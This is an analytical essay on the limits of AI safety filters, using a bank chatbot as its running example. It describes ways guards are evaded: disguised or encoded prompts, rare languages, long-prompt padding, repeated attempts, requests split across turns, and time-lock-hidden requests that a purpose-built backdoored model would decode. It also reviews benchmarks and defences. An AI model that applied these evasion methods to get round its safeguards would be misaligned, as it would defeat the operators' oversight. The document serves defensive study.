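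The models that guards protect have become safer in rare languages. On MultiJail, an older benchmark, models gave more unsafe answers in rare languages than in common ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats the test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages and finds that the gap has largely closed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in the common languages. A well-trained model may therefore refuse a dangerous request that its guard fails to understand. The bank can't count on this, because general models aren't trained to refuse requests for investment advice.

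### Text too long for the filter

A filter may also receive less of the text than the model does. If the operator cuts a long prompt to fit the filter, the model can act on a passage the filter never processed. Cutting can remove needed text even when the harmful part is in a predictable place. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's input begins with its policy and ends with the message it should judge, so trimming either end removes something it needs. Its software doesn't trim input by default, but in one trial the guard still labelled a harmful request safe when Oblakov and colleagues buried it in about 80,000 tokens of filler, roughly twice the length they had verified.

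HaloGuard's developers instead recommend splitting long text into overlapping windows and flagging the prompt if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs four passes through the filter. The false positive rate rises too. If each of n windows had an independent chance F of a false alarm, then

false positive rate for the whole prompt = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

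If each window has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 3.9% for four windows and 18% for twenty. Overlapping windows share text, so their errors are not independent and the real increase should be smaller. Like the segments Meta recommends, windows can still miss a violation that is split between them.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) shows that length can make a filter less accurate even when it processes the whole prompt. One component of kNNGuard compares a language model's internal signals for a prompt with those for 50 permitted and 50 prohibited examples. Its AUC was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but 0.554 on those over 1,000, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The examples were all short, and the model's signals change as text gets longer. Using longer examples for longer prompts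 raised the AUC to 0.722, and scoring the signals at every 256th token raised it to 0.828. Neither change required retraining.

Truncation did little damage in this test. A second component, which processed only the first 256 tokens, still scored 0.785 on the long prompts because the harmful topic ran through all of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a single harmful sentence deep inside an otherwise harmless document.

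### Undoing the disguise before scoring

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter scores it, for example by replacing look-alike characters or decoding a common encoding. This removes the tokenisation mismatch for any disguise the software can reverse. It takes little computing, but developers must anticipate each disguise, and a rule that repairs disguised words may damage computer code or names in another script. The filter can score both the original and the normalised text to avoid losing information, but this doubles its work.

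*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting encoded text without decoding it. The method divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Encoded text tends to break into short fragments, so it has fewer characters per token. The check adds little computation because the system has to tokenise the prompt anyway. But it detects unusual text rather than harm, so an operator who blocked everything it flagged could also block harmless code or text in languages that the tokeniser handles poorly.

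Translating every prompt into English would address the language mismatch if the translator knew the language and kept the meaning. HaloGuard's developers had trouble with both when they translated their training data. The translation models refused or softened some harmful prompts, and refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language. In a trial with Amharic, the model checking the translations rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. An operator translating live traffic could have the same problems, and translation would delay every message.

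### Screening the reply

A customer may disguise a question and still get a plain answer, such as "Yes, I'd put the £40,000 in the global equity fund." A filter on replies can catch this answer without decoding the question. Screening replies therefore avoids every mismatch on the prompt side, as long as the reply is in plain language.

This advantage disappears if the prompt also tells the model to disguise its answer. If the reply is in a code or a rare language, the reply filter has the same problem that defeated the prompt filter. If the prompt gives harmless words secret meanings, even a very capable filter could not interpret the reply without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had used such substitutions against Anthropic's earlier system, which checked prompts and replies separately.

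The new system replaced the old one's two filters with a single filter that scores the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The new system had about half the rate but used 50% more computing. These counts are small, and at the old rate testers would still have found two or fewer about one time in five. The new filter was also larger than the old reply filter, so any improvement may come partly from its greater ability rather than from the added context.

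The Southeast Asian benchmark offers separate evidence for showing the filter both the prompt and the reply. Llama Guard 3 flagged the prompt but passed the reply in 16% of the pairs where both were harmful. This rose to 26% when Tasawong and colleagues hid the prompt while the guard judged the reply. But seeing a harmful prompt also made the guard slightly more likely to flag a safe reply.

Screening replies also produces false alarms. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe replies on one test set and 56% of the 71 safe replies on another. The prompts in the second set were attempted jailbreaks, and the replies often stayed in character. The flagged replies included 22 of 40 refusals. The guard screened these replies without their prompts. An operator must also either hold back text while the filter checks it or accept that a user may see part of a prohibited answer before the filter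 stops it.

### Reading the model's activations

Another approach is to use the protected model's own interpretation of the text. If the model has worked out a disguised request, its activations, or internal signals, may carry a trace of the meaning. A small classifier called a probe can look for that trace. Because it uses the model's own processing, the probe has no separate tokeniser, vocabulary or input limit to cause a mismatch. For the activations ψ at token t, Cunningham and colleagues' probe computes

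z = W · ψ + b

where W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A higher z means that harm is more likely.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag those too. The researchers average z over 16 tokens and weight each position's contribution to the loss by the exponential of that average. A position that looks harmless then adds little to the loss, while a run of high scores in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

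The probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, their probe nearly matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

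Tehabsim and colleagues got much weaker results from detectors that use activations, including on jailbreaks in Zulu, a rare language. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the detector they studied most closely caught 75% of the Zulu jailbreaks on Llama 3 but only 3% on Llama 2. The four models they tested are old and small, and some may have understood little Zulu. If so, there was less meaning to detect and less danger in missing it. Their detectors also judged only the prompt and relied on at most 1,600 reference examples, while Cunningham and colleagues' probe covered one narrow subject, trained on far more examples and followed the reply as the model wrote it. The contrast suggests that a probe can miss a disguised request even when the model understands it.

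Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a model through an API would depend on the provider to run one. The probe must also be retrained whenever the provider changes the model, and attackers can learn to alter the activations it relies on.

### Better training or a better filter

Retraining works well against disguises developers already know. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests disguised with one character substitution. Its training examples had used a version of the substitution that differed from the test's in a few letters. After Oblakov and colleagues matched the two versions and rebalanced the disguised examples, the guard missed 12.5%, with no increase in size. They also made other changes to the guard, so the correction may not account for the whole gain. Still, a guard that fails when a few letters are substituted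 differently has probably memorised a substitution rather than learned how to decode one. HaloGuard's developers say they included common disguises in training so that the guard would recognise them, and did not expect it to learn arbitrary decoding. The model that checked their training data could not decode the encoded examples either, so they exempted those from the check.

However, the released HiveTraceGuard-Pro also blocks 26% of harmless requests under that same substitution. Oblakov and colleagues tried six rounds of additional data and one change of training objective, and repeatedly found that the model blocked either more of both harmful and harmless disguised requests or fewer of both. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show whether better data or a larger model would remove this trade-off.

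A filter as capable as the protected model would remove the mismatches in knowledge and language. It would also remove the input limit if the operator sent it the full text. But it would cost about as much to run as the model itself if it did the same amount of work, and most guards do far less. HiveTraceGuard-Pro gives its verdict in a single token, while a language model can write hundreds of tokens of reasoning to decode disguised text before it answers. Two models of the same size may therefore differ in what they can recover from a prompt.

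That difference matters most when the prompt explains a new code and asks the model to use it. Developers cannot put every such code in the training data, so the filter has to follow the explanation as well as the model does. More examples may help the filter recognise that a prompt contains a code, but it cannot judge whether the hidden request is harmful unless it can decode it. Mathematical proofs about the limits of filters rely on the same gap in ability between the filter and the model.

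## Repeated attempts and what can be proved

Someone who wants to get past a filter can try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.1% of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on p times the number of attempts, so an attacker can offset a tenfold cut in p by making ten times as many attempts.

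A filter's false negative rate on a test set is a poor estimate of p. It averages over prompts the developers collected, while an attacker picks prompts that seem likely to pass. The chance of beating the whole system can be much lower than p, because the model may still refuse the prompt or give a useless answer.

### When attempts depend on each other

A frozen filter gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt gains nothing, and close variants tend to pass or fail together. If an attacker's 1,000 attempts are ten ideas with 100 near-copies of each, the chance of success at p = 0.1% is closer to 1% than to the 63% expected from independent attempts. Differences between attackers also lower the share who succeed. If one attacker in ten knows a method that works 1% of the time and the rest know nothing useful, the average p is still 0.1%, but only about 10%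 of them will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts each.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn something about the filter from each verdict. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) gives efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to construct attacks on it, and demonstrates them on spam filtering. These methods don't carry over directly to neural networks, which are not linear, but an attacker can still use trial and error, and what the attacker learns stays true while the weights are frozen. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

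### Making attempts expensive

An operator can limit n without touching the filter. Suppose the bank closes an account after a blocked attempt with probability b. The attacker's chance of getting a prompt through before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.1% and b = 10%, this is about 1%. An account lasts about ten attempts on average, so an attacker would need about 100 accounts for a 63% chance of success. Opening that many is easy if each requires only an email address and hard if each requires a passport. Rate limits add delay. At 50 messages a day, 3,000 attempts from one account take 60 days, during which the bank's staff could notice the blocked messages.

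Bans also affect honest customers. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 permitted messages has the same 63% chance of triggering at least one block, so the bank can't reasonably close accounts after a single block. A run of blocks is better evidence of misuse, though an honest customer who keeps asking about a borderline subject could cause one too. None of these limits helps much if the bank uses a filter that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, because attackers can test prompts on their own copy as often as they like. They then need the bank's system only to check whether the model answers.

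### The spammer and the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each side responds to the other. The filter gives every word a weight, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate email, and flags a message if its weights add up to a score above a threshold. The spammer can change a message, but each change has a cost, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. In the simplest version, adding a word costs 1 unit and getting a message through earns 20. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the score below the threshold, and gives up on the message if they would cost more than it would earn.

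The filter then adapts to this strategy. When a message looks legitimate, the filter identifies the spam messages the spammer would have turned into it and adds up their probabilities. If the total is high enough, the filter flags the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They counted blocking a legitimate email as ten times worse than missing spam.

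| Spammer's move | Filter | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Original | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Improved | 93 | 0 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Original | 408 | 2 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Improved | 164 | 1 |

When spammers attacked by adding words to their messages, whichever side adapted last did well. The original filter missed every spam message once the spammer had adapted to it, and the improved filter did as well as if the spammer had never adapted. If an operator freezes a filter, the attacker gets to adapt last until the next release.

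The improved filter's success depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer believes the filter hasn't adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, the filter's results in the word-adding version swung between two levels without settling. When the spammer padded messages with innocent words, the retrained filter came to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them, so they looked innocent again in the next round's training data, and the spammer went back to them. Keeping older examples in the training data might dampen this cycle. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods designed for ordinary drift don't address it, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

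### Judging a program by what it does

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can stop every harmful attempt by judging what text means. They start from the fact that chatbots read and write computer code, so a filter enforcing a policy against malicious software must judge what a program will do. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

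The reasoning relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer it for all programs. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program deletes the user's files. For any program A, someone could write a program B that runs A in isolation from the files and deletes them if A stops. B deletes the files exactly when A stops, so the filter's answer for B would also show whether A stops. No algorithm can do that for every program, so such a filter cannot exist.

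The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, although they note that detecting malware is still hard in practice. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, nevertheless concludes that no algorithm can universally decide whether text is permissible. This is true if the texts include every possible program, but the difficulty comes from the programs. The proof gives no reason to think that "Should I put it in your global equity fund?" is hard to classify. An operator can also avoid the problem by accepting only one kind of error. The bank could block all code with little loss, but a company that sells a coding assistant could not.

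### A reply that could mean anything

Glukhov and colleagues offer another proof that works for text of limited length. It concerns filters that read only the model's reply, and it makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
- If a text is prohibited, so is any coded version that the user can decode.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

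For any permitted reply and any prohibited one, some code swaps the two, and the user might have asked the model to apply it. The permitted reply would then carry the prohibited message, so under the second assumption the filter must block it. The same argument applies to every permitted reply, so a consistent policy must allow either everything or nothing. At the bank, "The branch opens at nine" could be a coded form of "Put the £40,000 in the equity fund", and a filter that checks only the reply cannot rule this out.

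This proof treats a possible hidden meaning as sufficient reason to block, but in practice nearly every customer who receives that sentence wants to know the opening hours. A customer would also have to know the answer already to choose a code that swaps those two sentences. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a code that works on any reply, and simple codes of that kind usually produce text that looks nothing like a normal answer. Most importantly, the user normally has to explain the code in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the prompt and reply together, though users can still defeat these by splitting a request into harmless parts. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, which would also reduce the number of attempts.

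### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit for filters that are much faster than the model they guard. They rely on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for locking a message quickly in a way that takes a long time to undo. In the best-known version, opening the lock requires computing

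s = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in succession, so extra computers don't help. Whoever created the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Nobody has proved that other people lack one, but cryptographers have long assumed it.

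Anyone who writes a prompt makes many arbitrary choices, such as which of several suitable words to use. In their proof, Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who lets a locked request determine those choices. To anyone without time to open it, the locked request looks like random digits, so the prompt looks like one that an innocent user could have written. A model with enough time can recover the choices, open the lock and follow the request. A faster filter can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, so it has to pass both or block both. The proof assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in and that the filter can't inspect the model's weights.

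Ball and colleagues prove that a model vulnerable to this attack can exist, but they had to design it to search prompts for locked requests. On innocent prompts, it almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary model, so normal testing probably wouldn't reveal the difference. Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters to make untrusted models safe. But the bank needs a filter for only one model, and the theorem doesn't establish that this model would unlock such requests.

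The theorem also requires a larger difference in speed than its informal summary, "significantly faster", might suggest. In the formal version, the model's running time grows roughly in proportion to t, and the filter's must grow more slowly than t^ε, where ε is some number below 1. If ε were 0.5, making the puzzle 100 times longer would raise the filter's time limit only about tenfold. A filter that always takes a tenth of the model's time would eventually exceed this limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than leading chatbots, but whether a guard can solve a time-lock puzzle depends on how many successive steps it can take, not on how many parameters it has.

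Further theorems in the 2025 paper cover stronger filters under stronger assumptions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker can use, even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot recognise the harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on replies, but only for harm that the filter cannot observe directly. Their example is a business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain clients. In the proof, uncovering the harm takes vastly longer than writing the reply. A recommendation that a customer can read and act on is not hidden in this way.

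Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports the much broader conclusion that the results should hold for any system that relies on filters. Gluch told the magazine that the work shows people definitely cannot align language models from outside, without understanding their internals. The theorems do show that access from outside cannot guarantee safety for every possible model, but not that every pairing of a filter with a model has a hole, or that access to the internals would be enough to close one.

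### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, arguing in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any policy on any AI system, some prompts will evade it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In its announcement that June, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, quoted him as saying "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

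His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy prohibits infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a prohibited prompt longer by adding harmless text.
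2. For any number n, only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many prohibited prompts therefore need a program longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs accepts a proof that some prohibited prompt needs more than n bits. A program could then search through all prohibited prompts and all proofs until it found such a pair, and print the prompt. If the search instructions take 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long.
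4. That program would print the prompt using far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the proof that the checker accepted. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even though infinitely many of these statements are true.

The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. A filter can block the prompt without computing this length. Suppose the bank prohibited every prompt containing the word "fund" and no others. A one-line program could enforce that policy without error. Vassilev's theorem would still apply, since infinitely many prompts contain "fund" and, for large n, no checker can prove that any of them needs a program longer than n bits. The theorem can therefore hold for a policy that nobody can evade, so Vassilev's conclusion about evasion does not follow from it.

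Vassilev also gives a version for prompts that fit within a model's limited window. In one case of the proof, short programs can print every prohibited prompt, so the statement about program length is false and the theorem holds simply because the checker never accepts a false statement. Any finite collection of prompts also has a correct list of verdicts, which a program could in principle store. The obstacle is the size of the list, and Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every text that fits in a modern window.

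His informal argument about ambiguity is more persuasive than the theorem. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. If all three write the same words, a filter of any size has to treat them alike unless it has other information about the user.

### From an imperfect filter to a failing one

Even a sound proof that no filter is perfect would not tell operators p, the chance that a single attempt gets past their filter. A filter that misses half of all violations and one that misses one in a billion are both imperfect, but 1,000 independent attempts against the second have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a miss. An undecidable problem can also be easy in nearly every case that comes up. Operators therefore have to estimate p by testing.

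The proofs also give little reason to single out static classifiers, because none of them depends on frozen weights. Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, including a retrained classifier and an LLM judge. Vassilev intends his result to be equally general. His theorem would still apply after every update, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite, although NIST's announcement presents the result as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Ball and colleagues' main theorem is the exception, because it does not cover a filter with about as much computing time as the model. This is a reason to give a filter more computing time, which an LLM judge may or may not have.

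The case for updating a filter is stronger when it considers how attackers and operators respond to each other. NIST reports that Vassilev advises operators to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack cost more than attackers can afford. If attempts are independent, and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a first success is c/p. At £2 an attempt, including the cost of accounts, and p = 0.1%, the average is £2,000. An attacker who can use the successful prompt only once has to recover the whole amount from that use. If the prompt works 200 times before the operator updates the filter, the cost falls to £10 a use, and it would keep falling with further uses if the filter stayed the same.

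## Violations spread over several messages

An attacker who keeps retrying needs the filter to wrongly pass one message. Spreading a request over several messages can work without any such mistake, because the filter may be right to pass each one. F5 calls this prompt chaining and lists it among classifiers' weaknesses. It can also happen without a plan, as when a customer starts by asking what a fund is and six messages later may end up with a personal recommendation.

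### When no single message breaks the policy

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this failure conversational risk accumulation. They treat a conversation as a series of turns, each made up of a user's message and the reply. It fits their definition if it meets three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole breaks the policy.
2. Every turn t, scored alone, stays below the filter's threshold: max g(t) < τ.
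3. Some score that also uses the earlier turns reaches its own threshold: max G(t | earlier turns) ≥ θ.

The second condition depends on the filter. If a weak filter misses an openly harmful message, the conversation can meet all three conditions even though a better filter would have blocked that message on its own. The third condition excludes nothing unless the same score must also pass harmless conversations, because someone could write a score that flags any given conversation.

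Mishra and colleagues describe five patterns. In fragmentation, the user divides a prohibited request into questions with acceptable answers. In behavioural conditioning, the user keeps reframing a refused request until the model begins to comply. Aggregation leakage occurs when harmless facts about a person add up to a profile that the policy protects. In intent drift, the conversation moves gradually from a permitted subject to a prohibited one. Context poisoning means planting misleading text, such as an invented policy, that influences later replies. The patterns overlap, and Mishra and colleagues present them as a starting point.

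A customer at the bank might fragment a request into four questions, asking which funds the bank sells, which of them suit people who will retire within ten years, what share of their savings 58-year-olds usually put in such funds, and what that share of £40,000 would be. Each question can be answered with general information or simple arithmetic. Together, the replies give a 58-year-old with £40,000 the name of a fund and an amount to invest.

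### Adding up the scores

Suppose the bank's filter gives these four messages scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30. All four would pass even if the bank lowered its threshold from 0.70 to 0.5. The bank could try combining them. If each score were the probability that a message breaks the policy, and the messages were independent, the chance that at least one breaks it would be

1 − (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.71

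The filter would then flag the conversation. But the same rule gives a harmless chat of twenty messages, each scoring 0.05, a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, which is also above 0.5. Four more such messages would raise it to 0.71, so customers who write more are more likely to be flagged even if every message is harmless. The rule also estimates the wrong thing, because it calculates the probability that at least one message breaks the policy on its own, while the violation here is spread over all four.

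The bank could correct for length by subtracting the typical harmless score, 0.05, from each message's score before adding them up. The long chat would then total zero and the four questions 0.85. But a message scoring 0.01 would now lower the total by 0.04, so twenty such messages about opening hours would cancel 0.80 of the 0.85.

No rule that uses only the scores can solve this, because another customer might ask about a mortgage, a pension, a lost card and travel insurance and receive the same four scores. The two conversations differ in how their messages relate to each other, which the scores don't record.

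Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, offer some evidence that alarming words contribute little to a conversation being judged unsafe. They trained a model to find the parts of a user's messages that made a conversation unsafe, then deleted up to 15% of the user's words. In 926 conversations that Llama Guard had judged unsafe, deleting the words this model chose changed 50.6% of the verdicts to safe. Deleting words at random changed 17.7%, and deleting the words that looked riskiest on the surface changed only 7.2%.

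### What reading the history costs

The simplest remedy is to give the filter the whole transcript. The computation grows quickly with length, because a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most guards, compares every token with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation with 24 messages of 256 tokens each. The transcript has 6,144 tokens, so each layer makes about 37.7 million comparisons (6,144²). A filter that starts again from the beginning after every message would also process 76,800 tokens in total instead of 6,144, though it can avoid much of this by storing its earlier calculations.

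Hu and colleagues instead encode each message separately, which takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer. The overall saving is less than 24-fold because other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to length. A second, smaller network then relates the messages to one another, using one summary per message and referring back to individual words where they matter. The drawback is that the filter cuts each message to 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 messages, so it may lose a remark that gives a later question its meaning. Conversations in their own test have up to 102 messages.

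A third design keeps a running risk state, a short record that the filter updates after every turn. Mishra and colleagues' version, CRA-Net, tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening, how much it has revealed about each person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. A network with about 52,000 parameters combines these three main signals with a few others. It takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but calculating the three main signals takes 73 milliseconds for each new turn. That rises to 1.7 seconds in a 128-turn conversation, because the software recalculates them over the whole history. Llama Guard 3-1B read a complete eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so CRA-Net's small network saves little time as built.

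A running state doesn't require training. In Ma, Xu and colleagues' *THRD* (2026), a language model rates the newest message from 1 to 5, and the system adds a term for the history:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

R is the rating of the newest message. Ω is positive if the model judged that the earlier conversation showed harmful intent or that the previous reply helped with something harmful. If Ω is 2, a message rated 1 gets a score, F, of 3 and a message rated 2 gets 3.5, while a message rated 5 stays at 5. The history therefore counts most when the newest message looks harmless. The system refuses when F is high. It also adds a penalty when F has risen over three turns, but the formula counts an unchanged score as a rise, so three harmless messages with the same score also trigger the penalty.

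Ma and colleagues tested THRD against an automated attack in which several models plan a conversation together. On one test set, the attack succeeded on every request against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B and on 4.0% against the same model with THRD. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.6% to 12.4%. They also report that over 70% of multi-turn attacks first triggered a refusal at the second turn or later. The second message may have been openly harmful, however, so this doesn't show that detection depended on the conversation history.

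THRD needs extra calls to a language model for each message, and one of them still has to read the earlier conversation. Once THRD refuses a message, it also refuses every later one. Errors therefore add up over a conversation, as they do over the windows of a long prompt. If each message independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly refused, THRD would cut off 18% of twenty-message conversations. The rise in refusals was measured on single prompts, so it doesn't include these refusals.

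### Tests that length alone can solve

It is easy to build a set of conversations that a filter can sort correctly without recognising attacks. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, an older dataset with 1,800 conversations in the version they used. All 750 gradual attacks have three user messages and the other 1,050 conversations have one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly. Many of the one-message conversations are direct attacks, so a high score on this set also doesn't show that a filter can recognise harmless chats.

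A simple weighted sum of CRA-Net's three main signals had an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the one-message conversations with harmless chats of three user messages, the AUC fell to 0.083, so the sum nearly always rated the harmless chat as more dangerous than the attack. Ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do, and changing the subject raised the score.

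CRA-Bench is designed to keep classifiers from using conversation length as a shortcut. Its 1,200 artificial conversations all have eight user messages. Half are violations, divided equally among fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage, and the other half are harmless counterparts on matching topics. A second version rewords the templates, and an extended version adds two more patterns, for 2,000 conversations in total.

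Other shortcuts remained. CRA-Net's AUC fell from 0.993 on the first version to 0.829 on the reworded one, even though Mishra and colleagues retrained it. The first result had therefore depended partly on repeated phrases. When they trained CRA-Net without one pattern and then tested it on that pattern, the AUC was 1.000 for behavioural conditioning, 0.447 for fragmentation and 0.000 for aggregation leakage. For aggregation leakage, it ranked every harmless twin as more suspicious than every violation, because the twins discuss famous people such as Marie Curie and the software counted their names as sensitive disclosures.

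CRA-Bench also provides little evidence of how much conversation history improves detection. Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B both scored above 0.99 on the extended version when given whole transcripts. But the comparison includes no guard that scores one message at a time, so it doesn't show that such a guard would have missed these violations.

Mishra and colleagues then tested the filters on 750 of the CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. Each has three user messages. Llama Guard 3-1B's AUC fell to 0.695, while CRA-Net, trained only on the artificial conversations, reached 0.919 and Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. The attacks and the harmless chats come from different sources, so a filter could score well by recognising the source, as Fomin found with single prompts.

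Two details weaken these results further. When its threshold was chosen on artificial conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The results table also lists a false positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. At that rate, a tenth of the attacks would score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless chat, which would limit the AUC to 0.95. Qwen3Guard's reported AUC and false positive rate therefore can't both be right.

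Labels are also uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues had two people review the conversations labelled unsafe in their test set. When replaying a conversation without one passage had made the replies much safer, both reviewers judged the original unsafe in 84.2% of cases. When the label came only from language models' judgement, both reviewers judged the conversation unsafe in only 41.9% of cases.

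### A classifier trained on conversations

Hu and colleagues trained their two-stage filter on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were attacks. They compared it with general language models and with a simplified version of the filter that averages the messages instead of relating them to each other.

| System | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
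| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three analyses | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' filter, messages averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' filter, complete | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The complete filter had an F1 score of 0.94 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, then the top model in Anthropic's Opus line. The filter is far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 278 million parameters in its message encoder. A small classifier with frozen weights can therefore detect violations spread over a conversation, which is surprising given F5's account of prompt chaining.

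The size of the filter's lead is less certain. All four authors work for Zscaler, a security company, and they built the test. The test's harmless chats come from many of the same collections as the training data, and both sets include artificial attacks of the same kinds. Hu and colleagues removed exact copies and conversations with matching openings or endings, but the filter was still trained on data from these sources, and Claude may not have been. Attacks make up 42% of the test. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of the filter's flags would be correct.

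Access to more of the conversation doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In the two Llama rows, reading all of it instead of the last four turns barely changed the results, although the instructions also differed. Averaging the messages also uses the full history, up to the filter's limits, but it missed about three times as many attacks as relating the messages to one another did.

### When more history makes detection worse

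A detector designed for single prompts can get worse when it receives more text. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe, which calculates how a language model's weights would have to change to make a compliant reply more likely. GradSafe compares the direction of that change with the direction for known unsafe prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied it to one user message at a time, to several together, and to all of them at once, and took the highest score in each conversation. They tested it on 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 ordinary conversations of similar length from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

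| Text scored together | AUC with Llama 3.1 8B | AUC with Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| Three messages | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Seven messages | 0.736 | 0.555 |
| All user messages | 0.738 | 0.591 |

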